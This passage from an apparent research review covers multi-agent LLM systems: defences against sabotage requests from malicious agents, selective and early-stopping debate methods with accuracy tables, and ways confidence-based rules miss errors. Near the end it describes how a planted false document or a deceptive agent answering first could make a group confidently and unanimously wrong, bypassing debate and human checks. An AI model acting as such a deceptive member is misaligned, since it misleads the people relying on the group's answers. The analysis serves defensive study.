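Only the safety instructions reduced cooperation. The active memory prevented at least as much sabotage and left cooperation unchanged, perhaps because an example shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, which a general warning does not. Each sabotage figure comes from 180 runs, which is too few to rank the three best defences.

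The averages combine very different results for individual models. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every sabotage attempt, up from 80.6 percent, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7 to 16.7 percent. GPT-3.5 prevented less sabotage with active instructions than without them, though with 36 runs per condition this could be chance. GPT-4o-mini stopped half the attempts with or without the passive memory. A defence therefore needs testing on the model that will use it, with harmless requests as well as malicious ones.

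The loss of cooperation in daily work is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the requests were deliberately odd. If one message in twenty were this unusual and the instructions had no effect on the rest, the passive version would make agents reject about an additional 1.7 percent of all messages. The test measured only whether agents accepted requests, not whether the laboratory finished its work.

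*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "security tax" for a general trade-off between stronger controls and task performance. These results don't support such a general claim, because the planted memories had no measurable effect on cooperation. Berdoz and colleagues found a drop in agreement, but this is related evidence and not a replication, because they used a different task and measured a different outcome. Both studies tested warnings about other agents. Warnings about documents may do less harm, since the warning in *Misinformation Propagation* did not clearly lower accuracy when the documents were true.

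### Debating only when the first agent is unsure

A group can also save computation by debating only doubtful questions. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025), one agent answers first, and its confidence is the average probability of the tokens it wrote. If these probabilities aren't available, the agent states its confidence instead. If the confidence is above a threshold, the group returns that answer. Otherwise, two more agents answer, all three revise after seeing each other's answers and confidence, and the group votes.

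A question takes one call without debate and six with debate, so the average is 1 + 5d calls per question, where d is the share of questions that go to debate. The table gives results on 756 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories.

| Model | One answer | Full debate, 6 calls | Selective debate | Average calls, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 1.50 |
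| Ministral-8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 1.28 |

Selective debate avoids most of the calls that full debate makes and is about as accurate, but some of its lead over a single answer can't come from debating. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.02 calls per question, so only about three of the 756 questions went to debate. Debating those could have raised accuracy by half a point at most, but the reported gain is 1.5 points. A difference in prompts might explain the rest.

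On StrategyQA, the method averaged between 1.07 and 3.16 calls, depending on the model. It was more accurate than full debate for three models and less accurate for two, by 2.2 and 2.6 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it got one more question right out of 229 than taking a single answer did.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) object in *iMAD* that choosing a suitable threshold requires questions with known answers, and that models are often confident when they are wrong. In their method, one agent writes an answer, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether to start a debate. The researchers trained the classifier on two datasets not used in the tests.

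The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per question in brackets. The last column is the share of debates that would have corrected a wrong answer but that the classifier skipped.

| Questions | One answer | Vote of five | Full debate | iMAD | Helpful debates skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% (653) | 77.3% (3,482) | 81.9% (4,034) | 82.0% (1,300) | 40% |
| General exams | 86.8% (764) | 88.2% (3,772) | 89.5% (3,348) | 89.2% (1,010) | 51% |
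| School mathematics | 71.3% (618) | 74.5% (3,622) | 76.4% (3,446) | 84.8% (1,025) | 15% |

Across these and three sets of questions about images, iMAD used 57 to 70 percent fewer tokens than full debate. Fan and colleagues highlight a saving of up to 92 percent, but that is relative to a debate among five agents, which uses more tokens. iMAD can be more accurate than full debate because it also skips debates that would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In school mathematics, full debate did this on 14.0 percent of questions and iMAD on 2.7 percent.

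Both studies report greedy decoding as their default setting. If they also used it for the votes, the voters had little chance to give different answers, and the comparisons understate how well voting can perform.

Selective debate was nearly as accurate as voting, or slightly more accurate, in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the paper's system scored 87.2 percent with about 1,100 tokens per problem, while a seven-sample vote scored 86.4 percent with 5,200. Running the system five times and voting on the results raised accuracy to 88.0 percent but used slightly more tokens than the seven-sample vote.

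### Stopping when judgments are stable

Another way to save calls is to start every debate but end it early. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model debate judgments such as which of two answers is better. After each round, a program counts how many copies are right on each question and fits a curve to the distribution of these counts over the whole dataset. It then measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves for this round and the previous one. The debates stop when the gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

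The adaptive rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one point of accuracy compared with a limit of ten rounds. If no group agrees earlier, stopping after five rounds instead of ten reduces the number of calls from 77 to 42. But with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed limit of three rounds would have saved more calls. Its accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the adaptive rule's on all six datasets, and the adaptive rule took four to eight rounds.

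The rule also requires knowing the right answers to count the correct judges. A designer can use it with test questions to help choose a number of rounds, but a group of models can't use it to decide when to stop on a new question.

Stable judgments can also be worse than the first ones. On a set of sports questions, seven Llama-3.1-8B judges scored 81.8 percent with a plain vote but 73.7 percent when their debates became stable after seven rounds. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the judges tended to end up either all right or all wrong on a question, and both outcomes are stable.

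### When every member is confidently wrong

These savings depend on models being less confident, or disagreeing more, when their answers are wrong. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, answers in the most confident group were right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent in the least confident group. About one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong.

Misleading input can make this worse. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a false document leads the first agent to a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95. The group returns that answer after one call. If 30 percent of questions normally go to debate, the average is 2.5 calls. If one question in ten comes with such a document, the average falls to 2.35, so the group looks slightly more efficient even though it is wrong more often.

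A rule that stops the debate once members agree fails in the same way if the document convinces everyone in round 0. Quick agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A full debate might not correct the error either, but skipping it removes any chance of correction.

The effect of a deceptive member depends on whether it answers first. If an honest agent answers first and is confident, a deceptive peer never gets to argue. But if the deceptive member answers first and can state its own confidence, it decides the answer alone. If the first agent is chosen at random from three, that would happen on a third of the questions.

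There seems to be no published test of how often a confidence trigger or stopping rule misses a planted falsehood that makes agents confident and unanimous. *The Value of Variance* (2026) found that attacks on debates often raised measured uncertainty, as agents contradicted themselves and each other. A confidence trigger might catch those attacks, but not one that leaves all the agents certain.

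The closest measurement is of how often models agree on a wrong answer when no one has planted falsehoods. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on exam questions with ten options. Of the questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9 percent ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. A rule that acted on the models' answer whenever they agreed was wrong up to 32.1 percent of the time, depending on the subject.

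Their alternative averages the probabilities that the agents give to each option and keeps every option whose average is above a cutoff, which is set using questions with known answers. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person. Suppose the cutoff is 0.10 and the averages are 0.85 for A and 0.12 for B. Both options remain, so a person decides, even if all three agents prefer A.

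With a cutoff chosen to keep the right answer on the list at least 95 percent of the time, this rule flagged 81.9 percent of the 586 cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer after the last round. Simpler cutoffs on the top probability did about as well. Some right answers also go to a person, which takes up human attention.

The 95 percent guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used to set the cutoff. Suppose a false document raises the average for A to 0.97, leaving only A on the list. If the earlier questions contained no such documents, the guarantee no longer applies.

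A group can guard against this by checking some answers at random, however confident its members are. Random checks can catch unanimous errors, as they did in Krishnamaneni's model. The checks have to use evidence from outside the group, or they may repeat its mistake. Checking 5 percent of 1,000 answers takes 50 checks. If a tenth of the questions contain the same falsehood, there is a 99.5 percent chance that the 50 checks include at least one of them. A reliable check would reveal the falsehood, and the operator could recheck the other answers that depend on it.
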